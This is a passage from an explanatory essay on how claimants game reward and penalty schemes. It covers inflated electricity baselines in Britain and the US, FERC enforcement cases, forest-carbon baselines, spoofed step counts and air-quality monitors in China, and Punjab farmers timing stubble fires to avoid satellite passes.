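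NESO's meter data cover about 139,000 customers. The adjustment lowered the baseline in 77% of customer-events (one household in one event). On average, households used less electricity from about seven in the morning on event days, perhaps because people were thinking about energy or had planned to be out. If most households had been gaming the adjustment, most baselines would have gone up.

The 77% figure is weaker evidence of whether a minority was gaming, because the other 23% could include many gamers as well as people who happened to do their laundry that afternoon. Some of the downward adjustments may also result from averaging. A few days of heavy use raise a household's ten-day average, so its use on a typical day will be below that average without any effort.

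Both studies also have little or no data from Octopus customers, who wrote the forum posts. The meter data include no Octopus customers, and 92% of the survey responses came from customers of two other suppliers, E.ON Next and EDF. Octopus customers delivered more than half of the reduction that NESO recorded. An Octopus spokesperson told Utility Week that only a "handful" of its nearly 700,000 participants had reported large payments from gaming. The consultancy Future Energy Associates had noticed customers of certain suppliers using slightly more than expected in the adjustment window, though not enough to worry about.

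The best evidence on Octopus customers comes from the company's own research arm, the Centre for Net Zero. Its researchers compared 332,000 customers who had signed up by the first event with 654,000 who were invited but never joined. They also used late joiners and uninvited customers of another supplier as comparison groups. These comparisons don't use NESO's baseline, so customers couldn't distort them by inflating their baselines. The researchers estimated that Octopus customers saved 1,642 megawatt-hours. The official figure was 1,863, about 13% higher.

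Maria Jacob, one of the researchers, told Utility Week that the gap arose mainly because the rules didn't let anyone's reduction fall below zero. Suppose ten households make no effort, and by chance five each use 1 kilowatt-hour more than their baselines and five each use 1 less. Overall they have saved nothing, but the scheme records a saving of 5 kilowatt-hours and pays for it. Jacob said the analysis had found no evidence that gaming had a measurable effect.

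A small group could still have made good money without showing up in those totals. The gap between the two figures is 221 megawatt-hours. Only about 1,700 households could account for all of it by each adding 10 kilowatt-hours to their baselines in all 13 events that Octopus joined. The real number could be higher if other errors in the baseline pushed the official figure down, as the lowered baselines in NESO's data suggest. But with nearly 700,000 participants, serious gaming seems to have been rare in the first winter. It might not have stayed rare, since the posters were sharing a spreadsheet that calculated the profit.

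### What removing the adjustment fixed, and what it cost

NESO removed the adjustment before the next winter. It had also considered lengthening the window to up to twelve hours. Either change makes waste unprofitable at ordinary prices, as the table shows for a customer who pays 41p per kilowatt-hour and earns £2.25.

| Baseline rule, for a one-hour event | Rise in baseline from one extra kilowatt-hour | Extra payment | Profit or loss |
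|---|---|---|---|
| Three-hour adjustment | 0.33 | 75p | +34p |
| Twelve-hour adjustment | 0.08 | 19p | −22p |
| No adjustment, extra use at the same hour on one of the ten earlier days | 0.10 | 22.5p | −18.5p |

The last row shows what forum users called "plan B", which was to use as much electricity as possible at likely event times on ordinary days and so raise the ten-day average itself. For a single event, this pays only if the reward is above £4.10 per kilowatt-hour or the electricity costs less than 22.5p per kilowatt-hour. Two events close together share most of their ten earlier days, so one wasted kilowatt-hour could count twice and earn 45p, just enough to make a profit. But customers would have to guess when the events were coming, and most of the forum users who discussed plan B doubted that it was worth the trouble. NESO acknowledged the possibility but proposed no specific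 measure to prevent it, only a general rule that suppliers must act in good faith and report customers who inflated their use.

Without the adjustment, the baseline no longer responds to the weather. Suppose a home with a heat pump has averaged 2 kilowatt-hours in the event hour over ten mild days. On a freezing evening it would use 3, but its owner turns the heating down and it uses 2. The owner has saved 1 kilowatt-hour, but the scheme records no saving. On a mild evening after a cold spell, the same owner would be paid for using less heat, even though the home needed less anyway. NESO calls events when demand is high, which is often when it is cold, so the scheme will tend to underpay people with electric heating.

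The adjustment may not have been very accurate in the first place. It could not distinguish a household with low needs from one that had been saving energy since breakfast, so it reduced the reward for both. During one January event, use clearly fell, but the adjustment had lowered the average baseline so far that the official result was an increase. An adjustment for outdoor temperature would avoid this problem and give customers nothing to inflate, but it would treat a well-insulated flat and a draughty house alike unless NESO fitted it to each home.

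### Stadium lights at Camden Yards

No household in Britain seems to have faced a penalty for raising its baseline. One participant who kept a diary for the survey described gaming as against the spirit of the service, "although not against the rules". In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) treated similar, larger-scale conduct by companies as market manipulation.

PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, used to pay large customers for promising to cut their electricity use in emergencies. Enerwise, a company that recruited customers for the programme, had signed up the Maryland Stadium Authority, which owns the Camden Yards baseball park in Baltimore. PJM allowed several kinds of baseline, including one based on a customer's use in the hours surrounding an event. Under that baseline, using more electricity in the two hours before an event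 could make the customer's cut look larger.

On 24 September 2010, PJM announced an emergency that would begin two hours later. Witnesses in Baltimore then told PJM that they had seen the stadium lights come on, although the Orioles had no game there that day. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) with Enerwise, stadium staff testified that the company had told them to "turn on everything" they could before an event. They had done so before all three emergencies in 2010. They had also switched on lights and ventilation before a test in August 2009, then turned them off fifteen minutes before it started.

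FERC did not trace any payment to the lights. In the 2009 test, Enerwise's customers in the area had beaten their combined target by more than the stadium's tricks had added. In 2010, PJM noticed the extra use before paying and switched to another baseline, under which the stadium had met its commitment anyway. Enerwise had to give back $20,726 because of a different problem with the stadium's two backup generators, which could cut out when they ran together. Enerwise had promised PJM the output of both before anyone had repaired them, and sent an engineer to bypass a safety sensor for the test.

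Enerwise also paid a penalty of $780,000, about 38 times its unjust profit, and agreed to spend $500,000 on better metering and controls for customers. It accepted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

### Two paper mills in Maine

The Maine cases involved much more money. ISO New England, the region's grid operator, paid large users that offered, a day ahead, to take less power from the grid. A new participant's baseline was its average hourly use of grid power between 7am and 6pm on its first five business days. After that, the baseline changed a little each day to reflect recent use, except on days when the operator had accepted an offer. If the operator accepted a customer's offers every day, the customer could keep its original baseline indefinitely.

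The Rumford mill needed about 95 megawatts and normally produced nearly all of it with its own generator. In 2007 Richard Silkman, who ran the consultancy Competitive Energy Services, proposed a plan described in FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against the firm. For the five baseline days in July, the mill turned down its generator during the day and bought power from the grid. Its grid use rose from between 5 and 10 megawatts to between 30 and 45. On 31 July it began running the generator normally again and collecting money for the apparent reduction in grid use.

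The mill then offered a reduction almost every working day at $50 per megawatt-hour, the lowest price the programme allowed. The market price was nearly always higher, so the operator accepted, and the inflated baseline stayed in place. The mill expected to spend $120,000 on extra power during the five days. Its claimed reduction for the first day brought in $36,193, and at that rate it would recover the expense within a week.

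A smaller mill in the town of Lincoln did much the same with a 3-megawatt cut. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), the mill confirmed with the company that had enrolled it that daily offers would freeze its baseline. But it was less careful than Rumford. It missed the deadline for offers on five days and had offers turned down on two others, which let some ordinary days into the average. By February 2008 its baseline had fallen from 19.39 to 17.73 megawatts.

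| | Rumford | Lincoln |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the mill's own generation | 30–40 megawatts | 3 megawatts |
| Cost of replacement power over five days | $120,000 | $10,000 |
| Payment for the first day | $36,193 | $5,015 |
| Total cost to New England's electricity customers | $3.34 million | $445,901 |
| Mill's share | $2.84 million | $379,016 |

The payments stopped in February 2008, when ISO New England tied its minimum offer price to fuel prices. The minimum rose from $50 to $121 per megawatt-hour. At that price the operator would reject offers more often, and each rejection would add a day of true consumption to the baseline.

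According to the journalist Turkel, Silkman's side believed FERC's case would fail in a fair court. The rule that froze the baseline was in the programme's published manual, and the programme was open to customers with their own generators. But FERC argued that each daily offer was a statement to the operator that the mill was willing and able to reduce its use, when it had no intention of doing so. On this view, the accurate meter readings were no defence because the false statement was in the offer. Rumford's managers seem to have had doubts. They repeatedly asked the consultancy whether the plan was legitimate, and Silkman and his firm assured them it was.

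Rumford agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return its $2.84 million, but it was bankrupt by then. Under its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), FERC accepted $3.04 million in total, only about $200,000 more than the mill had gained. Lincoln denied setting out to create a misleading baseline. In 2013 FERC imposed a $5 million penalty on Lincoln and told it to return $379,016, but it also went bankrupt. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) with Lincoln turned the penalty and the repayment into claims on any remaining assets. Each mill accepted the facts in its agreement but neither admitted nor denied fraud.

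Silkman and his firm held out longest. FERC had ordered them to pay about $8.9 million, and in December 2013 it went to court to enforce the order. They settled in November 2020 for $1,475,000, payable over seven years, again without admitting or denying the violations, according to *2021 compliance enforcement* (2021), a committee report in the Energy Law Journal. That was about nine times the $166,841 the firm had earned from the scheme. The settlement ended the case without a ruling on whether the plan was fraud or a clever use of a bad rule.

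### Were inflated baselines widespread?

FERC's cases show only what a few companies did and someone noticed. Chen and Kleit (2016), in *Money for Nothing*, looked for signs of the same behaviour across a group of 71 customers in a PJM programme around Philadelphia between January 2010 and August 2011.

To set a weekday baseline, PJM averaged the four highest-use days among the last five weekdays on which the customer had not sold a reduction. Because customers chose when to offer reductions, they had some control over which days counted. Chen and Kleit give the example of a shipbuilder that uses 100 megawatts on Mondays and Tuesdays, when it makes steel, and 60 the rest of the week. If it offers reductions only from Wednesday to Friday, its baseline stays at 100. It is then paid for a 40-megawatt reduction while working exactly as usual.

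Chen and Kleit could not observe intentions, so they looked for behaviour that would make little sense for an honest participant. After several hot days, a customer with air conditioning has a high baseline. When the weather cools, the customer's electricity use falls without any effort, but so does the price of electricity. An honest participant would prefer to sell reductions on the hot days, when they earn more, while someone exploiting the baseline would wait for the cool day. Chen and Kleit call this a "seemingly unattractive free-money opportunity". They tested whether participants took such opportunities, and whether they did so more often with experience.

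They concluded that baselines were systematically higher than participants' estimated normal use, especially among experienced participants, and that manipulation was widespread in that group and grew over time. Prices cannot have been the only incentive, because PJM paid less for each reduction in those years than after April 2012, when a new FERC rule took effect.

The evidence is indirect. Chen and Kleit had no record of what customers used outside the hours when they were selling reductions, so they had to estimate normal use statistically. A building manager might also find it easier to turn down the air conditioning on a mild day, without intending to manipulate the baseline. The effect of experience may have arisen because customers who happened to have generous baselines made money and stayed, while others left. The experienced group could then appear to be manipulating their baselines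 even if nobody had learned to do so. The paper provides stronger evidence that PJM overpaid than that participants intended this.

Participants could ask PJM to adjust their baselines for temperature, but they seldom did. The adjustment would have removed much of the gain from waiting for a cool day. Britain's automatic adjustment also accounted for the weather, but it relied on the customer's own use that afternoon, which the customer could change.

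### Baselines that describe something that never happened

A grid operator can at least check what a mill used last July. Projects that protect forests earn carbon credits for trees that people would otherwise have cut down, so their baseline is a forecast:

credits = carbon per hectare × (predicted loss − observed loss)

Suppose a project's developer predicts that people would clear 2,000 hectares a year without the project, and satellite images show that they cleared 500. If each hectare holds the equivalent of 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the project earns 600,000 credits. But if people would have cleared only 600 hectares without it, the project saved 100 hectares and should have earned 40,000 credits, so the other 560,000 represent no reduction in emissions.

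The developer can raise this baseline with a pessimistic forecast of forest loss, which may be sincere, without felling any trees. Someone has to decide which past years to project forward, which nearby forest is comparable, and whether a planned road will bring in loggers. Each choice can be defensible on its own and still increase the predicted loss.

A developer has less room to choose the baseline if it comes from what actually happens in similar forests without a project. This is close to how the Centre for Net Zero compared Octopus customers with people who hadn't joined. The method depends on the forests being similar. A project on steep land far from any road will look successful beside a forest that loggers can easily reach, even if its guards never patrol. AI estimates of how much carbon a forest holds can improve one part of the formula, but they don't make the predicted loss any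 more certain.

Energy-efficiency payments have the same problem. Suppose a company offers shoppers a small discount on efficient light bulbs and claims the savings from every bulb sold. In its baseline, the company assumes that every buyer would otherwise have chosen an inefficient bulb. If nine in ten would have bought the efficient bulb at full price, the company caused only a tenth of the savings it claims. The bulbs and the savings are real, and nobody has used extra electricity to create those savings.

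American Efficient received payments from PJM and from MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, for a supposed energy-efficiency project. In April 2026, FERC found that the project "did not actually cause reductions in energy use" and that the company had manipulated both markets. FERC ordered American Efficient and its affiliates to return $407.7 million to PJM and $2.1 million to MISO, with interest, and to pay a $722 million penalty.

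That comes to more than $1.1 billion, over a hundred times what FERC first demanded from Silkman and his firm. FERC may collect much less than it orders, as the Maine cases showed. A dispute over causation is also harder to settle than one about a paper mill's generator, because there is no record of what millions of shoppers would have bought, whereas Rumford's operating records showed what the mill normally did.

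## Feeding the sensor false input

Claimants who spoof a sensor falsify the reading itself, which inflating a baseline doesn't require. They either give the device false input or alter its data.

In a scheme that rewards walking, a phone registers jolts as its owner walks and counts them as steps. An app sends the count to a server, which adds points to an account. This process relies on four assumptions, and someone can cheat if any one of them is false: walking caused the jolts, the phone was with its owner, the count arrived unchanged, and each account belongs to a different person.

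Two vehicle-testing companies in the Chinese city of Datong falsified readings at the device, though neither was earning an environmental reward. In May 2026 one of them put an oil-temperature probe in a can of hot water instead of a car's engine, and its records showed oil above 80°C, according to the Datong Ecology and Environment Bureau's penalty notice, *行政处罚决定书* (2026). The probe may have measured the water accurately. The other company used a simulator in place of the vehicles' onboard computers and was caught because vehicles of different makes had reported identical identification codes, according to the bureau's *行政处罚决定书* (2024).

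| Step | What the scheme assumes | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The real activity, or the real air, causes the reading | A machine rocks a phone, or cotton blocks an air sampler |
| Device | A genuine sensor produces the reading | A simulator takes the sensor's place |
| Location | The sensor is where its owner registered it | A weather station sits in a garage |
| Transmission | The readings arrive complete and unaltered | An official leaves out the worst hours |
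| Payment | Each account belongs to a different person | One player runs a dozen accounts |

### Steps that nobody walked

Ant Forest is a game inside Alipay, a payment app run by the Chinese company Ant Group. Since 2016 it has given players points for low-carbon acts such as walking, taking the subway or paying bills online. Players spend the points to grow a virtual tree, and when it is fully grown, Ant Group and its partners plant a real one or protect a piece of land. Each point is supposed to represent one gram of carbon dioxide avoided. The game has about 700 million users and has led to the planting of 548 million trees, by the company's count.

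The phone's own pedometer provides the evidence that someone has walked, according to Dialogue Earth's *Can mobile payment apps spur green living?*. In November 2024, the BBC's *Fake step counts and point farms* described how players fake their steps. Li Yulan (a pseudonym), a 64-year-old retiree, had bought a device that swings her phone back and forth. She said that a little over two hours of shaking usually gave her more than 18,000 steps. She also used three other phones to send points to her main account, a transfer the game calls watering.

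These devices were on sale years earlier for 20 to 60 yuan ($3 to $9), and sellers promised 6,000 to 7,000 steps an hour, according to Sixth Tone's *The Gadget That Boosts Your Step Count While You Nap*. One seller had sold 150,000. Many buyers wanted the steps for purposes other than growing trees. Some were students whose university required 10,000 steps a day, and others wanted to top the daily step ranking on the messaging app WeChat. Sales are therefore a poor measure of how many people cheat at Ant Forest. One of the game's more demanding trees then required about 850,000 steps, or 47 sessions like Li's.

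Players can also pay someone else to collect points. A long-time player told the BBC that sellers on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by Ant Group's affiliate Alibaba, typically run about a dozen accounts each and fill them with fake steps. One customer paid a seller 26 yuan a month to water his trees. Another shop sold certificates for 14 trees for 45 yuan.

Some players pool their points to grow trees faster. Zhishanlin, a group with about 150,000 members, asks for as much as 1,000 points a day, and its administrators have posted advice on fake step counts, rocking devices and extra accounts. Earning 1,000 points would take 20 subway rides or more than nine hours on a shared bicycle. Members can also earn points in other ways, such as shopping, so the quota doesn't prove that they cheat, but it makes cheating tempting.

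Ant Group's *Instructions to Alipay Ant Forest Users* (2021) forbid players to buy or sell points and watering, or to fake green travel. The company can take back the points and close the account. Wang Xiaoying, who runs the programme, told the BBC that it had blocked 26,000 accounts and identified 70 pieces of cheating software. Ant Group also limits how many steps and subway rides count. This makes a rocking device less useful on one account, but a player can get round the limit by opening more accounts. The blocked accounts amount to about one for every 27,000 users, but nobody outside the company knows how many cheats it missed.

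### What harm a false step does

Wang said that players' points do not count towards Ant Group's own carbon targets. If so, Li's false steps don't allow anyone to emit more, unlike an empty HFC-23 credit. They may even lead Ant Group to pay for planting an extra tree. But if the company plants a fixed number of trees each year, Li may be taking one that an honest player would have earned.

False points do more damage when people quote the totals as a climate benefit. Ant Group has advertised 38 million "tonnes" of points. The UNFCCC's *Alipay Ant Forest* (2019), a page celebrating the project, describes points as a reward for each step users take to cut their emissions. According to Eco-Business' *Do mobile payment games spur green living?*, China's environment ministry credited the game with offsetting 7.9 million tonnes of carbon emissions by August 2019, when it had planted 122 million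 trees. Desert trees no more than three years old are unlikely to have absorbed the 65 kilograms each that this implies, so the ministry's figure probably includes points. If so, rocking devices have inflated an official statistic by an unknown amount.

The total may have bigger problems than cheating. Players can earn points by watching advertisements or scrolling through pages of "eco-friendly" products without buying any. A commuter who has always taken the subway earns 52 points a ride without changing anything, which is a failure of additionality. Li did tell the BBC that the game had led her to walk and cycle more, but the total combines her real walks with the ones her phone recorded and she never took.

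### Chinese air readings before and after automation

In China, officials' superiors judge them partly on local air quality, and the reward for good air quality is a good performance review and perhaps a promotion. One environmental official told a court that being judged this way had put him under "immense pressure", according to Caixin's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017).

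Until about 2012, local environmental bureaus in China could make the air look cleaner without tampering with a sensor. They collected the readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them, so a bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or report a lower number. Between 2012 and 2014, the government connected the monitoring stations to a system that sends each reading to Beijing in real time.

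*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) used this change to estimate how much pollution the bureaus had been hiding. It covers PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, at 654 stations in 123 cities. The instruments and the method for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so any sudden jump on the day a city switched over would have come from the reporting. Reported PM10 rose at once by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, around a third of the average level the stations recorded afterwards.

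The air did not get worse on those days. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, and neither did the monitors at US consulates in five Chinese cities. Reported sulphur dioxide did not rise significantly either, but bureaus had little to gain by under-reporting it because PM10 had determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time. This pattern is hard to explain except by deliberate under-reporting. But only 33 of the 74 cities that Greenstone and colleagues could examine individually had a statistically significant jump, and the jumps tended to be larger in poorer and more polluted cities.

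Automation made it much harder to alter readings on their way to Beijing. Officials who still wanted lower readings had to go to the station and change what the instruments took in.

### Cotton in Xi'an

In February 2016 one of Xi'an's monitoring stations moved to the roof of a university building. Li Sen, who headed the district's monitoring unit, used the move to get a key and memorise the password, although the ministry barred local officials from entering. He and his subordinates then stuffed the samplers with cotton, which restricted airflow and lowered the readings. Li did this 12 times himself in about a month, and the court papers list 28 acts of tampering in all, according to Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018). His superior, He Limin, had told him "to do whatever it takes" to bring pollution readings down.

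The readings gave them away. InforMEA's *Guiding Case No. 104*, a summary of the court record, compares the station with its neighbours:

| PM10 reading | Tampered station | Average of nearby stations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March, 7pm to 10pm | Fell from 361 to 213 | Rose from 316 to 361 |
| 6 March, 4pm to 5pm | Rose from 188 to 426 | Fell from 318 to 310 |

Staff at the national monitoring centre noticed the low figures during an audit on 5 March. Two of the subordinates went back on 7 and 9 March to delete surveillance footage. By then the ministry had the false readings, which it used in its air-quality rankings of 74 cities.

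In June 2017 the court sentenced Li to 22 months in prison, He to 19 months, and the three subordinates to 15 or 16 months each. Their crime was disrupting a computer system. The court reasoned that the sampler was part of an automated data system, so blocking it with cotton made the system malfunction, even though nobody had touched the software. The court convicted He despite his argument that he had only gone along with the tampering. In a separate case in another district of Xi'an, two officials received 17 and 19 months. Their station had shown about 15 micrograms of PM2.5, the finer particles, when others in the district showed more than four times as much.

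### Six stations in Linfen

In January 2017, the ministry summoned the government of Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi province, over its air pollution. Two months later, the head of the city's environmental bureau asked an official to find ways to "beautify" the data. The people who tampered with the stations were promised 3,000 yuan a month and given masks, hats, helmets and gloves to hide their identities, according to China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data*. Between April 2017 and March 2018, they interfered with six stations more than 100 times according to China Daily, or "nearly 100" times according to SHINE's *North China city criticized for environmental offenses*.

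Once again the national monitoring centre noticed abnormal data and told the ministry, which sent inspectors. In May 2018 a court sentenced five people, including the bureau's head, to between six months and two years in prison. Another 11 received four to six months in a detention house.

The tampering in Linfen lasted almost a year, compared with about a month in Xi'an, perhaps partly because it covered six stations. The monitoring centre can check a sampler with cotton in it against neighbouring stations. But if someone tampers with every station in a city, their readings can match, and the centre has to compare them with stations further away, where the air may really be different.

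Comparing nearby monitors can raise suspicion of tampering but can't prove it. *Bias detection of PM2.5 monitor readings using hidden dynamic geostatistical calibration model* (2019) compared a monitor in the city of Langfang with the nearest one in Baoding. The gap between their readings was widest in the winter heating season, when pollution was extreme. Tampering would produce this pattern, but so could a difference in how many homes near each monitor burned coal.

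Tampering doesn't always lead to prison. Caixin's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018) reports that in Xinyu, where a truck had sprayed water near a monitor, the officials responsible received warnings and demerit points, and the driver lost his job. Spraying is harder to classify than using cotton because it can remove dust from the air around the monitor, so the reading may be accurate for those few metres but wrong for the rest of the city.

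### Was tampering common after automation?

The court cases include only people who were caught, so they cannot show how common tampering is. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, looked for signs of it in five large cities from January 2015 to June 2017. They used readings from government stations to predict the hourly PM2.5 reading at the US embassy or consulate in the same city, and flagged the hours when the predicted and actual readings differed by an unusual amount. Chance alone should have produced about 1,012 flags in 101,245 hourly readings. They found 1,390, and the government figure was too low in 68% of them. Shanghai was the only city without an excess of flags.

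They also tested the method on stations where they thought they knew whether tampering had occurred. It did not produce more flags than expected for pairs of stations in Taiwan, where they had no reason to suspect tampering, but it did for the stations in the cities of Xinyu and Xinyang that officials had tampered with in September and October 2017.

Turiel and Kaufmann put most weight on the timing. The flags for low government readings came mainly when the embassy's monitor showed heavy pollution, which is when an official would most want to hide it. But the method partly produces this pattern itself. It flags times when the embassy's reading was unusually high for what the government stations showed, so the flags will cluster at high embassy readings even if everyone is honest.

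The flagged differences are also small. Averaged over all the hours in the study, they lower the government's figure by less than 0.2 micrograms per cubic metre. Cities were trying to reduce their annual averages, and a change that small would hardly have helped. Either the tampering achieved very little, or some of the disagreements had innocent causes, or there was more tampering than the method could find. The method could miss tampering because it flags brief departures from the usual relationship between the monitors. If a station read 10% low all the time, that would be part of the usual relationship and would not be flagged.

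Researchers can no longer repeat this comparison with new data because the United States stopped monitoring air quality at its embassies in 2025. *Air pollution spiked after the Trump administration stopped embassy monitoring* (Lambert, 2026) describes a new study suggesting that ending the monitoring raised local pollution by 24% to 33%. If that is right, the embassy monitors gave governments a reason to keep the air cleaner, as well as exposing bad data.

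A Chinese environmental code in force since 15 August 2026 prohibits interfering with sampling, swapping samples and altering the conditions around a monitor, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026). China's environment minister said in September 2026 that fraud by monitoring agencies was still a serious problem.

### Sensors that earn tokens

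To feed the sensors false input in China's official network, local officials had to get into stations they were not allowed to enter. In some newer networks, such as WeatherXM, the person who profits from the readings keeps the sensor at home. The owner buys a weather station or air sensor, installs it and earns tokens, a cryptocurrency issued by the network.

*DePIN* (Chiu, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024), a paper on decentralised physical infrastructure networks, describes how a sensor's owner could cheat. The owner could alter the sensor's software, or use a computer to imitate a sensor and send invented readings, perhaps under many names. They could also leave the device intact and change its surroundings, for example by putting it in a bad location. The paper calls this last method arguably the main threat to these networks.

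This is a warning about what owners could do, and the paper does not report catching any of them doing it. Three of its four authors work at WiHi, a company with an interest in such networks, and they argue that well-designed tokens can solve much of the problem. The warning is still believable, because the Ant Forest players and the Xi'an officials did much the same things to other sensors. But it does not establish how often owners of token-earning sensors do them.

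The way networks set payments can add to the risk of false input. Restuccia, Das and Payton (2015), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Participatory Sensing*, found that most reward designs for phone-based sensing at the time paid the same regardless of data quality. Under such a rule, an invented temperature reading earns as much as a real one and is easier to produce.

### What a signature proves

A common defence is to have each device sign its readings. The maker gives the device a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. The device calculates a signature from each reading and its private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the reading, and the check fails if someone changes 21.4 degrees to 21.5 after the device signs it. A tamper-resistant chip can hold the private key so that the owner cannot easily copy it to another machine.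 The chip can also help show that the device is running its original software.

A valid signature therefore supports one statement:

this device produced this reading, and nobody has altered it since

The network is paying for a different one:

this was the temperature at this place at this time

To infer local air quality from a signed reading, the network's operators also have to know that the sensor is accurate, that the device is where its owner says it is, and that the air around it is like the air nearby. The signature isn't evidence for any of these. If the sampler in Xi'an had signed its readings, the signature on its reading of 213 would have been valid, as would signatures from a phone in a rocking device or a temperature probe in a can of hot water.

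Even the narrower statement holds only if the chip keeps its key secret. Chiu and colleagues point out that someone with physical access to a device can get past its software protections. The owner of a bank card usually wants the key in its chip to stay secret, but the person with access to the sensor is the one the network has reason to suspect.

Signatures make large-scale cheating more expensive. Suppose a station costs $400 and earns 50 cents a day, so an honest owner recovers the cost in 800 days. Without signatures, a cheat could imitate 100 stations on one computer and make $50 a day almost at once. If each station needs its own chip, the cheat has to buy 100 stations for $40,000 and also wait 800 days to recover the cost. But the cheat could keep all 100 in one garage and claim that each was in a different town, while an honest owner would have to find 100 separate sites.

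To catch a sensor kept in a garage, the network has to compare each station's readings with those of its neighbours, as the monitoring centre in Beijing did. This works badly where stations are sparse. If the network pays extra for readings from areas it does not yet cover, its highest payments go to the stations with the fewest neighbours to check against.

Networks can also require a deposit, known as a stake, which the owner loses if a check catches them cheating. If the check has a 1% chance of catching a false station on any day, and the station earns 50 cents a day, the deposit has to be more than $50 to make cheating unprofitable. But if the check also wrongly flags an honest station once in 1,000 days, a $50 deposit means its owner loses an average of 5 cents a day, a tenth of their earnings. The owner of a station in a frosty hollow, where the temperature differs from the neighbours',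 would probably lose more.

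## Acting where the verifier does not look

A claimant who uses a blind spot leaves the sensor alone and does the harm where or when it isn't measuring, so every reading is accurate. If the sampler in Xi'an had run only on certain days, the officials could have asked nearby factories to burn coal on the other days instead of blocking the sampler with cotton.

The best-documented case is rice stubble burning in the northern Indian states of Punjab and Haryana. The authorities there mainly ban burning and fine farmers who do it, so most farmers are trying to avoid a penalty rather than earn a reward. The case is therefore better evidence about verification than about rewards, but a farmer who can hide a fire from an inspector could hide it from a payment scheme in the same way.

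### Fires after the satellites have passed

Most of Punjab's farmland grows rice in summer and wheat in winter, with little time between the two. Harvesting machines leave 8 to 12 inches of stalk in the field, and burning is a quick way to clear it. A court banned burning in 2015 and told state governments to fine farmers 2,500 to 15,000 rupees (about $30 to $190), as Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues explain in *Money (Not) to Burn* (2023). Hiring a machine to bale the straw costs about 1,000 rupees an acre, or 5,000 rupees for a typical farm in their sample, while burning at a different time of day costs nothing.

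In August 2021 the Commission for Air Quality Management, an Indian government body, decided to count fires with MODIS and VIIRS, two heat sensors on American satellites, according to ThePrint's *Are farm fires going uncounted?*. The satellites are in polar orbit, circling from pole to pole while the Earth turns beneath them, so each one crosses a given place at fixed hours. They pass over India between 10:30am and 1:30pm and again between 10:30pm and 1:30am, according to Shaastra's *No smoke without fire* (2026). If a farmer lights a fire at 5pm and it is out by 8pm, the official count misses it.

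A geostationary satellite stays about 36,000 kilometres above one spot on the equator, so it can send an image of the same area every 10 to 30 minutes. From that height, a single pixel can cover several square kilometres, so small fires don't show up.

The think tank iFOREST compared both kinds of satellite in its *Stubble Burning Status Report 2025*. It also mapped burn scars using Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites that take much more detailed images. The table combines figures from Shaastra and from The Week's *Satellites missing most farm fires in Punjab Haryana* (2025).

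| Measure | Punjab | Haryana |
|---|---|---|
| Change in official fire count, 2021 to 2025 | −92% | −90% |
| Change in burnt area | −37% (2022 to 2025) | about −25% (2019 to 2025) |
| Large fires that occurred after 3pm | 3% in 2021, over 90% in 2024 and 2025 | Most of them since 2019 |

In 2025, Punjab's official fire count was 8% of its 2021 level. Burnt area had fallen 37% from its 2022 peak, so it was still at least 63% of its 2021 level. The satellites therefore recorded at most about an eighth as many fires per square kilometre burned as in 2021.

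Scientists at the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) reported the same shift in a short paper in *Current Science*. In 2020, fires in the two states peaked at about 1:30pm. By 2024 the peak had moved to about 5pm, and farmers were burning within a narrower span of hours. Hiren Jethva, an atmospheric scientist at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, used a South Korean geostationary satellite and found that most fires now burn between 4pm and 6pm, according to NASA. He also counted more fires in 2025 than in 2024, while the Indian government reported 53% fewer.

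ISRO and iFOREST both used European Meteosat data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The satellite Jethva used is a separate source, and so are 30 air sensors that a Japanese-led project placed in Punjab, Haryana and Delhi. In 2024 the sensors recorded more pollution than the official fire data could explain. When the researchers moved the peak of burning in their computer model from the afternoon to 6:30pm, the model's results matched the sensor readings much better.

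Burning later may also do more harm. On winter evenings the wind is weaker and smoke mixes into a shallower layer of air, so pollution builds up near the ground overnight.

### Were farmers avoiding the satellites?

ISRO's scientists interpret the later and narrower burning hours as "an informed adjustment by farmers to avoid detection". This is an inference, because satellite data can't show farmers' motives.

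Ravindra Khaiwal, a public health researcher in Chandigarh, called the claim unsubstantiated in 2024. He credited the decline to better enforcement and alternatives to burning, and argued that satellites detected over 95% of fires in the morning passes, not the evening ones. But a 5pm fire has gone out hours before the evening passes, so satellites would detect few fires at night under either account.

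Khaiwal is right that part of the fall is real. Punjab now has about 160,000 machines for managing stubble, according to Business Standard's *Farm fires fall on paper, but are satellites missing evening-hour burning?* (2026), and iFOREST itself treats the smaller burnt area as a sign that farmers are using alternatives. More machines would explain why fewer farmers burn, but not why those who still burn do it three and a half hours later in the day.

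Farmers could have practical reasons to burn later in the day, although one such reason, letting the sun dry the straw, also applied in 2020, when they burned at midday. They might also be avoiding inspectors on the ground, who are probably easier to avoid towards evening. That would still be evasion, but a satellite that watched all day would not necessarily stop it.

The dates fit the satellite explanation in Punjab, where the shift came after the commission settled on MODIS and VIIRS. They fit less well in Haryana, where most large fires were already burning after 3pm in 2019, two years before that decision. Haryana's farmers may have known about satellite monitoring before it became the standard method, or they may have had another reason to burn late. ThePrint had earlier found some farmers changing their burning times on purpose. Deliberate evasion is the most likely explanation for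 much of the shift in Punjab, but nobody has shown how many farmers practiced it.

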